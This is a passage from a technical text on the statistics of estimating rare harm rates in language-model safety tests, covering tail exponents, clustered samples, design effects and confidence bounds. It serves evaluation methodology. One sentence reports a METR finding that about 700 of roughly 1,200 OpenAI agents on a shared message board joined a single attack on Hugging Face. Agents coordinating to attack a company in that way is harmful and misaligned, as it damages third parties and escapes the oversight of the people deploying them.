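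The upper limit strongly affects the average. A power law with α of 1 or less and no upper limit has an infinite average. With α = 0.5 and limits at both ends, the average is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest values. If the running example's highest p(x) were 0.1 instead of 1, the overall harm rate would fall from 10 to about 3.2 per 100,000. A small test would rarely show whether the upper limit is 0.1 or 1, because about 81% of samples of 1,000 queries from the original distribution contain no query above 0.1.

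### How the scale changes the tail

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare values, describes a tail by its *tail shape*, ξ. A power law has a positive ξ, equal to 1/α. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, and a tail that ends at an upper limit in the way the running example does has a negative ξ. Well below its limit of 1, the running example has ξ = 2. Close to 1, its density is almost flat, changing by only 1.5% between 0.99 and 1, and a flat density that stops at a limit has ξ = −1. An analyst could therefore find either a very heavy tail or none in the same distribution, depending on where the fit starts.

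Taking logarithms also changes ξ. If a quantity X exceeds x with probability x^(−α), then

P(ln X > t) = P(X > e^t) = e^(−αt)

This is an exponential curve, so a power law in X becomes a tail with ξ = 0 in ln X. Probabilities are often put on the *logit* scale instead, ln(p/(1 − p)). For small p, it is almost the same as ln p, but it rises without limit as p approaches 1. The running example has these tail shapes on the three scales:

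| Scale | ξ well below the upper limit | ξ close to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | −1 |
| ln p | 0 | −1 |
| logit of p | 0 | 0 |

Every query has the same risk and rank on all three scales. Jones and colleagues use a fourth, −ln(−ln p), which also has no upper limit. A claim that p(x) is heavy-tailed therefore means little without a stated scale and range of values.

### Severity scores

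A yes-or-no judge counts a mildly harmful output and a catastrophic one equally. Some studies instead give each output a *severity score*, whose distribution can have its own heavy tail. This tail affects the expected damage, which a few very severe outputs may dominate, but not the harm rate, r, once the judge's definition of harm is fixed.

Many severity scores have an upper limit, which distorts their tails as it does the tail of p(x). Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four open-weight models each continue 30,000 short texts. The program Detoxify then scored each continuation's toxicity between 0 and 1. Fits to the top 5% of scores gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean a very heavy tail. After a logit transform of the scores, fits to the top 1% gave ξ between −0.18 and 0.

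Zhou concludes that the tails are light and that the upper limit made them look heavy. The raw scores did fit the standard extreme-value curve poorly for three of the four models. However, a logit transform would also turn a power law in small raw scores into a tail with ξ = 0, so the second set of fits cannot rule out a power law over part of the range. The two sets of fits also cover different portions of the data. Zhou's results are better evidence that tail shape depends on the scale used than that one scale gives the true shape.

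Scores that cluster near the limit also don't distinguish bad outputs from worse ones. For Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the top 1% of scores were above 0.9, and the raw fit gave ξ = −1.01. Zhou shows three of this model's continuations that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument.

Limits on output length have the same effect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured severity by the number of tokens generated, since runaway outputs waste computing power, and cut outputs off at 20,003 tokens. In one test, the median length for both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B was the cutoff, so the data could not show how long the longest outputs would have become.

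Severity also depends on the inputs. Eshra and colleagues built prompts by choosing random points in the space where a language model represents its tokens and joining the nearest tokens. With prompts built from Nemotron-Nano-9B's own space, 54.5% of its outputs reached 20,000 tokens. With prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, the estimate was 0.93%. They present these figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often such outputs occur in use.

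Models with similar average severity can differ sharply in their worst cases. *SHARP* (2026) found this by comparing the average of each model's worst 5% of scores, using a logarithmic score that combines several kinds of social harm. The probability of any harm was less useful for assessing the worst cases because it quickly approached its maximum.

### Weights in reweighted sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a distribution where harm is more common. To correct for this, it weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Angell and colleagues used this method for their smallest values of p(x).

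A weight can be much larger than 1, unlike a probability. The weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token, the original model's probability for that token divided by the sampled model's, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the sampled model does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A sample will usually miss the outputs with the largest weights, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate jumps when one of those outputs appears.

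*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows that importance weights can have infinite variance even with ordinary distributions. The paper uses draws from one exponential distribution to make estimates about another that is three times as wide. The weights then follow a power law with α = 1.5, or ξ = 2/3, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. Even with 100,000 draws, the estimates made large jumps. The sample variance is always finite, so it does not reveal the problem.

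*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that when the weights have a power-law tail, the average of their m-th power is finite only if ξ is below 1/m. The weights therefore have a finite average only if ξ is below 1, and a finite variance only if it is below 1/2. Vehtari and colleagues stabilise estimates by replacing the largest weights with values from a fitted curve. They found that these estimates remained useful up to a ξ of about 0.7 and became unreliable above it.

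A heavy tail in the weights comes from a poor match between the two distributions and is weak evidence of how p(x) varies across queries. A tester can make the weights' tail lighter by choosing a better sampling distribution, without changing the model's risk.

### Harm probabilities near zero

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the term for the opposite end of the distribution, where p(x) approaches zero. They wanted to explain why the share of harmful requests that never succeed in N attempts often falls as a power of N. For any single request, the chance that all N independent attempts fail is (1 − p(x))^N, which falls exponentially.

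The power law provably comes from the requests with the smallest p(x), the chance that a single attempt at request x succeeds, because these usually take the most attempts. If the density of p(x) near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), with b above zero, then the share of requests with no success after N attempts falls as N^(−b) for large N. The converse also holds under mild conditions.

The share of requests that have never produced a harmful output can fall slowly even if no value of p(x) is high. Suppose p(x) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.001, so that b = 1. About 10% of requests have still not produced a harmful output after 10,000 attempts each, and about 1% have not after 100,000. If every request instead had the average p(x) of 0.0005, only 0.7% would remain after 10,000 attempts and practically none after 100,000. Ignoring the values near zero therefore makes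 repeated attempts look more successful than they are. A test that misses the high values of p(x) has the opposite effect and makes the model look safer than it is.

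## How much confidence is lost when samples are not independent?

The running example's 100,000 outputs come from only 1,000 queries, so they carry less information than 100,000 independent outputs would. The loss depends on how many outputs share a query and how similar those outputs are.

### Where dependence comes from

For a fixed query x, separately sampled outputs are independent, and each is harmful with probability p(x). But the tester does not know p(x), so a harmful output is evidence that p(x) is high, which raises the estimated chance that the next output for that query is harmful. In the running example, a randomly chosen output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, but after one harmful output, the chance for another output from the same query is 1 in 3.

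Results on different queries can also be correlated. Many test sets are made by filling in a few templates or rewording the same request, and a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. When a single language model writes all the queries, they share its patterns, and the test may lack whole kinds of query that people would send.

Samples from the same conversation are also dependent, because each reply becomes part of the next query. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) treats everything that one user asks as a single group, or *cluster*, and assumes independence only between users. Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also affect one another through shared files, memory or messages.

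The tokens within an output are not separate trials either. The model picks each token based on the ones before it, and the judge gives one label to the whole text, so a harmless answer of 500 tokens counts as one harmless trial.

Test sets do not always record which prompts are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to infer clusters of related prompts from numerical representations of their meaning. The paper found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks, so treating every prompt as independent overstated the amount of evidence.

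### The variance of an estimate from repeated outputs

Suppose the tester draws K queries independently from D and samples m outputs for each. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of harmful outputs for query i, and write p for p(x). The variance of p̂ᵢ has the same two parts as Miller's sum for a single output, except that averaging over m outputs divides the scatter from sampling by m:

Var(p̂ᵢ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m

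The estimate r̂ is the average of K independent shares, so its variance is

Var(r̂) = Var(p)/K + E[p(1 − p)]/(Km)

Extra outputs per query leave Var(p)/K unchanged. Only more queries can reduce it.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the part of a single label's variance that comes from which query arrives:

ρ = Var(p) / [r(1 − r)]

It is 0 for the even model from the first section, where all queries carry the same risk, and about 0.5 for the patchy model. It would be 1 if every query produced harm either always or never. Substituting ρ into the variance gives

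Var(r̂) = [r(1 − r)/(Km)] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The left-hand bracket is the variance that Km independent outputs would give. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, a standard tool in survey sampling. The *effective sample size* is the number of outputs divided by the design effect.

In the running example, the average of p² is

∫ p² · f(p) dp = (2/3) / 19,998 ≈ 3.33 × 10⁻⁵

Subtracting r² (10⁻⁸) from E[p²] gives Var(p), and dividing by r(1 − r) gives ρ ≈ 0.33. With m = 100, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.333, or about 34, so the 100,000 outputs are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The standard error is 18 harmful outputs per 100,000, nearly twice the rate the tester is trying to measure. It would be 3 per 100,000 if the outputs were independent.

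Sampling more outputs from the same queries would barely help. Ten outputs per query already give an effective sample size of 2,500, and as m grows, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ, which is only 3,000 here.

### A clean test of 100,000 outputs

If the 100,000 outputs were independent, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs would be (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 0.005%. But they come from 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each, and a query with harm probability p produces no harmful outputs with probability (1 − p)^100. This probability averages 0.9983 over the running example's distribution, so the chance that all 1,000 queries produce no harmful outputs is 0.9983^1,000, or about 19%.

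A tester who finds no harmful outputs and applies the rule of three to 100,000 trials will report an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, although the true rate is 10 in 100,000. If the test finds one to four harmful outputs, the exact 95% upper bound for 100,000 independent trials is also below the true rate. In the running example, about 60% of tests find four or fewer harmful outputs, so the upper bound is too low far more often than the intended maximum of 5%.

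Replacing 100,000 with the effective sample size of 2,900 also gives the wrong probability of a clean test, about 75% instead of 19%. The design effect describes variance, and distributions with the same average and variance can differ greatly in how often they produce no harmful outputs. The table compares three distributions of p(x) that all have r = 1 in 10,000 and ρ = 1/3.

| Distribution of p(x) | Chance that 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each show no harm |
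|---|---|
| The running example | 19% |
| Beta(0.0002, 1.9998) | 43% |
| 1/3 for 3 queries in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 74% |

In the running example, many queries are moderately dangerous, so a test has a chance of finding a harmful output. In the bottom row, all the risk lies in a few queries, which most tests miss. Kaur therefore calls it a heuristic to put the effective sample size into a binomial formula.

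### How alike are related outputs in practice?

Even weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1 and 25 prompts per template, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the nominal one.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.90, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

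Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared problems that share a source in two datasets. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school arithmetic template, and variants of the same template were nearly interchangeable. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and tasks from the same repository had little in common.

| Cluster | Outputs per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Source |
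|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | *Who Gets Named* |
| Maintenance rule | about 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | *DiagnosticIQ* |
| Arithmetic template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | Qiu |
| Software repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 | Qiu |

None of these studies measured rare harm, so their values of ρ cannot replace the one a safety test needs. The correlation depends on the model as well as the test. Qiu found that ρ was mostly between 0.007 and 0.073 across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified.

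The design effect correction applies to estimates of a rate, but not automatically to comparisons between models. When two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so the difference between the scores is less noisy than either score. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would adjust its uncertainty in the wrong direction.

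### Dividing a budget between queries and repeats

For a fixed total of T = Km outputs, the variance of r̂ is

Var(r̂) = {m · Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]} / T

This is smallest at m = 1 whenever p(x) varies at all. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, assuming new independent prompts are freely available. The table shows four ways to allocate the running example's 100,000 outputs.

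| Queries × outputs per query | Effective sample size | Standard error, per 100,000 | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 1 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 25,000 | 6.3 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 2,900 | 18 | 19% |
| 100 × 1,000 | 300 | 58 | 58% |

Queries are not always free. Someone may have to write them, or a long conversation or software environment may have to be set up before the model can respond. If each new query costs c_q and each output costs c_o to sample and judge, the most precise estimate for a given total cost comes from

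m = √[(c_q/c_o) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With ρ = 1/3 and a query that costs 50 times as much as an output, the best number of outputs per query is m = 10. A tester needs an estimate of ρ to use the formula, but a rough one is enough to rule out 100 outputs per query here.

The number of available queries may also be limited. Miller calculates how much repeated answers reduce the variance for a fixed set of questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce it by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The same fractions apply to the running example, because ρ is 1/3 in both cases.

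Rewording the queries may be a better use of the remaining budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan was to use all 200 questions in the pool and then add new wordings, which roughly halved the error. With a plan that only added questions, the error stopped falling once the pool ran out. Reworded queries are still related to one another, so they cannot replace new ones.

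These rules are for estimating the overall harm rate. A tester who wants to know p(x) for particular queries, or to find the most dangerous one, has good reason to sample each query many times.

### Clustered standard errors

A tester can allow for dependence without estimating ρ. In 2024, Miller recommended *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences, for language-model tests with related questions. Let s be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, let s̄ be the average over all n outputs, and let c run over the clusters. Then

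SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_c [Σ_i (s_ic − s̄)]²

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction widen the interval, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

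Suppose the running example's test finds 10 harmful outputs. If they come from 10 different queries, the clustered standard error is 3.1 per 100,000, almost the same as the ordinary one. If they all come from one query, the clustered standard error is 10 per 100,000, as large as the estimate. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the total.

A closely related method, the *cluster bootstrap*, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the test results, with replacement, recomputes the estimate each time, and uses the spread of those estimates as the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free library that automates this for repeated answers to one question or for questions about one passage. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, uses 10,000 such draws from 489 clusters.

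Both methods fail when no sampled output is harmful, as the textbook interval does. Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample also contains no harmful outputs.

Both also give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and notes that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *MisleadQA* sets a minimum of 20. Qiu measured the problem by drawing many small tests from a large pool whose true score was known. With 100 arithmetic problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time and cluster-bootstrap intervals 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, cluster-bootstrap intervals contained it 53% of the time. With one repository they never did,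 because every bootstrap draw returned the same cluster.

When harm is rare, the standard error can be unreliable even with many clusters. The running example has 1,000 clusters, well above any of these minimums, but on average fewer than two of the queries produce any harmful output. The standard error depends almost entirely on those few queries, and it cannot reflect dangerous queries that the sample missed. Zeng and colleagues mention the wild bootstrap as an alternative when there are few clusters. This method randomly changes the signs or sizes of whole clusters' deviations, so it cannot help when a test finds no harmful outputs, because all the deviations are zero.

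Zeng and colleagues' proof for their intervals requires the square of the largest cluster's size to be small compared with the total sample size. If one user's messages formed a cluster of 1,000 in a sample of 100,000, the square would be 1,000,000, ten times the total, so the proof would not apply.

### Beta-binomial models and counting clusters

A tester who finds little or no harm can model the variation in p(x) directly. The *beta-binomial* model assumes that p(x) follows a Beta(a, b) distribution and that outputs are independent once p(x) is known. Its parameters are related to the harm rate and the correlation by

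r = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The chance that all m outputs for one query are harmless is

[b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

Each harmless output makes the next one more likely to be harmless, so the fractions rise towards 1. Raising the product to the power K gives the chance that the test produces no harmful outputs. For a given ρ, the 95% upper bound is the rate r at which this chance falls to 5%.

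A clean test, in which every output is harmless, can't be used to estimate ρ because the clusters show no variation, so the tester has to get ρ from elsewhere. The beta-binomial model can supply the separate interval that Kaur recommends for grouped prompts, but the bound depends strongly on ρ. This table shows how the bound changes with ρ for a clean test of 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each.

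| Method | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Outputs as independent trials | 3 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 13 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.33 | 36 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.9 | 190 |
| Queries as trials | 300 |

The bottom row counts a query as one failure if any of its m outputs is harmful, which requires no value of ρ and no assumption about the shape of p(x). Let q be the probability that a random query fails. The first output alone is harmful with probability r, so q is at least r, and any upper bound on q is also an upper bound on r. Because the queries are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/K.

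The tester would get the same bound by keeping only one output per query. The other 99 outputs do not lower the bound, but they make an unsafe model less likely to pass. In the running example, the chance of a clean result falls from 90% with one output per query to 19% with 100. If the queries come from templates, each template counts as one trial, provided the tester drew the templates independently. An adaptive attack campaign also counts as one trial, and Kaur calls for repeating it with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

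The beta-binomial model's intervals can also miss the true value too often when the data do contain failures. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a language model that classifies the same items repeatedly and tends to repeat its own mistakes. When the correlation was 0.5, nominal 95% intervals for how common a category was contained the true value 75% of the time under the beta-binomial model and 35% under a model that assumed independence. At the highest correlation, these figures fell to 44% and about 20%. Unlike a safety test with a perfect judge, the simulation treats the true labels as unknown, which makes estimation harder, but it shows that modelling the correlation doesn't always restore a valid interval.

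To correct the ordinary interval, Qiu estimates ρ from separate data, such as a pilot test or earlier systems' results, and multiplies the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For average scores on concentrated tests, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the arithmetic problems and to about 95% on the programming tasks. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% on tests from 20 templates and 76% on tests from ten.

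This remedy is hard to apply to rare harms. The arithmetic pilot needed 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the test it was run for, even though correct answers were common. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a pilot of that size would usually produce no harmful outputs and so give no information about ρ. Scaling up the interval after a test with no harmful outputs would not help either, because the interval's width is zero.

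### Four flagged prompts in Claude 2's model card

The estimated rate depends on what counts as a trial. In the Claude 2 result discussed earlier, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. Dividing those 4 prompts by the total of 1,640 responses mixes two units. The resulting 0.24%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, does not measure the rate per prompt or per response.

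Counting prompts in both the numerator and the denominator gives the interval quoted earlier, 0.33% to 3.09%, for the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in five tries. But users receive single responses, and the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4, if each flagged prompt produced one, to 20, if all five responses to each were harmful. According to Kaur, the model card says that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, which is a sign of strong correlation within a prompt.

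Kaur concludes that the rate per response cannot be recovered. It can still be bounded, because the chance that at least one of five responses is harmful is no smaller than the rate per response and no larger than five times that rate. The interval for prompts therefore gives a range for responses of about 0.07% (a fifth of 0.33%) to 3.09%. The upper end is five times that of the interval from dividing 4 by 1,640. The calculation assumes that the 328 prompts are independent, and templates or paraphrases among them would widen the range further. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would narrow it without new samples. Kaur found no such information about dependence in any of the nine public documents mentioned earlier.

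### Failures that arrive in clumps

Correlated failures also change the chance of at least one harmful output after release. Statisticians who study extremes in dependent sequences describe clumping with the *extremal index*, θ, a number between 0 and 1. It is roughly 1 divided by the average number of failures in a clump, so it equals 1 when failures arrive singly. For n outputs with a low harm rate r, the chance of at least one failure is approximately

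1 − e^(−θnr)

Suppose we expect a deployment to produce 10 harmful outputs, so nr = 10. If they are independent, at least one is almost certain. If they occur in clumps of 100, then θ = 0.01, the expected number of clumps is 0.1, and the chance of any harmful output is about 10%. The expected number of harmful outputs is still 10, because each clump contains 100.

Failures can be correlated when agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined one attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

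The extremal index also explains why the effective sample size gave the wrong chance of a clean test. In the running example, an average of 10 harmful outputs come from about 1.7 queries, or six per query, so θ is about 0.17. For finding any harm at all, the 100,000 outputs are equivalent to θn, or about 17,000, independent ones. For estimating the rate, they are equivalent to only 2,900, because variance depends on the squares of the clump sizes, so the largest clumps dominate it.

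When a test finds no failures in n outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. Clumping raises that bound to 3/(θn). If failures arrive in clumps of 100, θ is 1/100, so 100,000 outputs without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. The tester must get θ from another source, since a test with no failures contains no clumps to measure.

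## How is a tail exponent estimated, and when can it be trusted?

The running example sets the tail exponent α at 0.5, but a real tester would have to estimate it. Testers use α to extrapolate, for instance from a handful of queries with p(x) above 0.0025 to the much rarer queries above 0.25. Two theorems justify extrapolating with a standard curve, provided the data reach far enough into the tail.

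### Two limit theorems

Let M be the largest of n independent draws from some distribution. As n grows, M usually drifts upwards, so statisticians subtract a constant a_n and divide by another constant b_n to keep it in view. If the rescaled maximum (M − a_n)/b_n settles down to a distribution that is not a single point, then up to a shift and a change of scale that distribution must be

G(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)], where 1 + ξx > 0

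with exp(−e^(−x)) as the version for ξ = 0. This is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, name a family for each of the three kinds of tail shape described earlier: Fréchet for positive ξ, Gumbel for zero and Weibull for negative ξ.

In *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, AidanGoth (2023) compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which describes averages. He warns that forecasts of a maximum can be badly wrong if the forecaster is wrong about the tail. For example, human height follows a bell curve only within two or three standard deviations of the average, so a forecaster who assumes the bell curve holds further out will underestimate the height of the tallest people.

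The theorem describes a limit but doesn't specify how large a sample must be for that limit to be a good approximation. In the running example, the largest p(x) among 1,000 queries has a median of 0.016, and near that value the distribution still looks like a power law with ξ = 2. Among a million queries the median is 0.986, where the upper bound of 1 makes the family Weibull.

The maximum uses only one value per sample, which wastes data. A companion theorem covers every value above a high threshold u. If X exceeds u, call the excess y = X − u. Under broad conditions, as u rises, the share of excesses larger than y approaches

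(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. This is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. Its ξ is the same as in the theorem for maxima, and σ sets the scale. Fitting it to the exceedances is the *peaks-over-threshold* method.

An exact power law above u is the special case σ = ξu. Substituting that value gives (1 + y/u)^(−1/ξ), which equals (X/u)^(−α) with α = 1/ξ. Assuming a power law therefore leaves only α to estimate.

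### The Hill estimator on five values

The usual way to estimate it comes from a 1975 paper by Bruce Hill. If X follows a power law above u, then ln(X/u) follows an exponential curve with average 1/α. So the analyst averages ln(X/u) over the k exceedances and takes the reciprocal:

α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Suppose a tester knows p(x) exactly for 2,600 queries, and p(x) exceeds u = 0.0025 for five of them, about the number expected in the running example.

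| p(x) | Multiple of the threshold | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 32 | 3.47 |
| 0.04 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.69 |

The logarithms add up to 10.40 and average 2.08, so ξ is about 2.08 and α̂ = 1/2.08, or about 0.48. The standard error is α̂/√k = 0.48/√5, or about 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval for α from 0.06 to 0.90.

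Now extrapolate to p(x) = 0.25, which is 100 times the threshold. The share of exceedances that lie beyond it is 100^(−α).

| α | Share of exceedances above 0.25 | Such queries per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 76% | 1,460 |
| 0.48 | 11% | 210 |
| 0.90 | 1.6% | 30 |

The upper end of the interval is nearly 50 times the lower end. The true figure in the running example is 100 per million. It is below the central estimate mainly because the tail of the true distribution falls faster than a pure power law as it approaches its maximum of 1.

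With only five values, the symmetric interval is a rough guide. For an exact power law, the average logarithm follows a gamma distribution, which gives a 95% interval for α of 0.16 to 0.99. The extrapolated shares then range from 49% down to 1.1%, still a factor of about 45. Neither interval accounts for variation in the number of exceedances, which could have been three or eight in another 2,600 queries.

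The tester also would not know p(x) exactly. With the running example's 100 outputs per query, the lowest nonzero share the tester can measure is 0.01. About 0.17% of queries would produce at least one harmful output and so appear to have a p(x) of 0.01 or more, but only 0.09% really do. The others are safer queries that happened to produce one harmful output. A tail fitted to those measured shares would partly reflect sampling noise.

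The Hill estimator has another weakness, which more data can't fix. Every logarithm in the sum is positive, so the formula always returns a positive ξ. Scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 have no heavy tail, yet the estimator gives them an α of about 19. A generalized Pareto fit would give the correct value, ξ = −1. However, generalized Pareto fits are less precise. With k exceedances, their estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for the Hill estimator.

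### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to choose u, or equivalently the number k of largest values to keep. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues write the result of that choice as a sum:

ξ̂ ≈ ξ + (ξ/√k) · Z + B

Here Z is a random number drawn from the standard bell curve, and B is a bias that appears because real tails only approach a power law. Raising the threshold keeps a smaller fraction of the data, which normally reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier.

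p(x) poses an extra difficulty because its distribution departs from its power law at the top as well. The table shows what the Hill estimator would typically return on 100,000 queries from the running example, again with every p(x) known exactly.

| Threshold | Queries above it | Typical estimate of α | Standard error, α̂/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9,991 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 990 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
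| 0.01 | 90 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 1.07 | 0.23 |

Raising the threshold until the bias disappears, as textbooks advise, would make the estimate worse here. The estimates at 0.01 and 0.1 describe reasonably well how fast the curve falls near its ceiling, but they are not the exponent that holds over the six powers of ten below that.

Analysts often draw a *Hill plot*, which shows the estimate for every k, and look for a flat stretch, but some distributions never give one. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) mentions several that are known for "Hill horror plots", including some whose tails become power laws only very slowly. Other analysts skip the plot and use a fixed rule, such as keeping the largest tenth of the data or the largest √n values.

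Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, consider the visual method too subjective. To measure how a wrong threshold affects the estimate, they simulated 5,000 data sets of 2,500 values each that followed a power law only above 100. The average estimate was accurate with the threshold at 100, but its error grew quickly as the threshold fell below 100 and slowly as it rose above. A threshold somewhat too high is therefore safer than one too low, at least for quantities with no upper limit.

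Another approach is to estimate B and remove it. This requires estimating two more parameters from the same data. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues compare several families of corrected estimators and find that their ranking depends on the distribution and the tuning. They also cite an earlier result that no family is best for every distribution and threshold.

### Exceedances that are not independent

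The standard error α̂/√k is valid only if the k exceedances are independent. Suppose that each of the five dangerous queries had ten rewordings with nearly the same p(x). The tester would have 50 exceedances and would report a standard error of 0.07, but the correct figure would still be about 0.21 because the data contain only five separate pieces of information. The estimate itself would not change, so the tester could not detect the problem from it. As with harm rates, the remedy is to resample whole clusters of rewordings, which works poorly when there are only a few clusters.

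Dependence also makes tests of whether a power law fits less reliable. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) says that virtually every data set of interest in the study of complex systems violates the assumption of independence. Earthquake magnitudes, for example, are correlated in space and time. The review describes a correlated series that is constructed to follow a power law exactly, yet the standard test would reject the power law. This happens because correlated values deviate further from their long-run distribution than independent ones do, and the test counts the extra deviation as misfit.

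*Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) raises the same objection to comparisons between competing curves. It proposes reporting how strongly correlated the data would have to be for the evidence against a power law to disappear. For a set of templated prompts, this threshold would be more informative than a single p-value.

### Is the tail a power law at all?

Any set of values above a threshold yields an α, whether or not a power law describes them. The traditional check is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that fitting a line to such a plot "can be grossly erroneous", and Clauset and colleagues show by how much. (They define the exponent by the density rather than the survival function, so their figures are higher by 1. Those given here follow this text's definition.)

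In a test on 10,000 values drawn from a power law with α = 1.5, the maximum-likelihood formula, which is the Hill estimator with a known threshold, returned 1.50. Fitting a line to the histogram returned 0.39, or 0.19 with bins of increasing width. Fitting a line to the survival function returned 1.487, but the reported error was 0.0003, about 40 times smaller than the actual error of 0.013. The reported error was too small because neighbouring points on a survival curve share most of their data, which makes the curve look smoother than the evidence warrants.

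Even a straight line with the right slope is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues plotted three samples of 100 values, one from a power law, one from a log-normal (whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and one from an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight.

The log-normal introduced earlier as an alternative to the running example shows why. Its survival function falls with a local exponent of 0.66 between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, 0.79 between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and 0.93 between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. A true power law would have the same exponent throughout. But a sample of 1,000 queries from this log-normal has only about 24 with p(x) above 10⁻⁴, so the standard error on any estimated exponent is about 0.14 or more, which is too large to detect the change.

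Clauset and colleagues replace the ruler with a procedure in three steps.

1. Choose the threshold. For each candidate u, fit α to the values above it and find the largest vertical gap between the data's survival curve and the fitted one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the u with the smallest gap.
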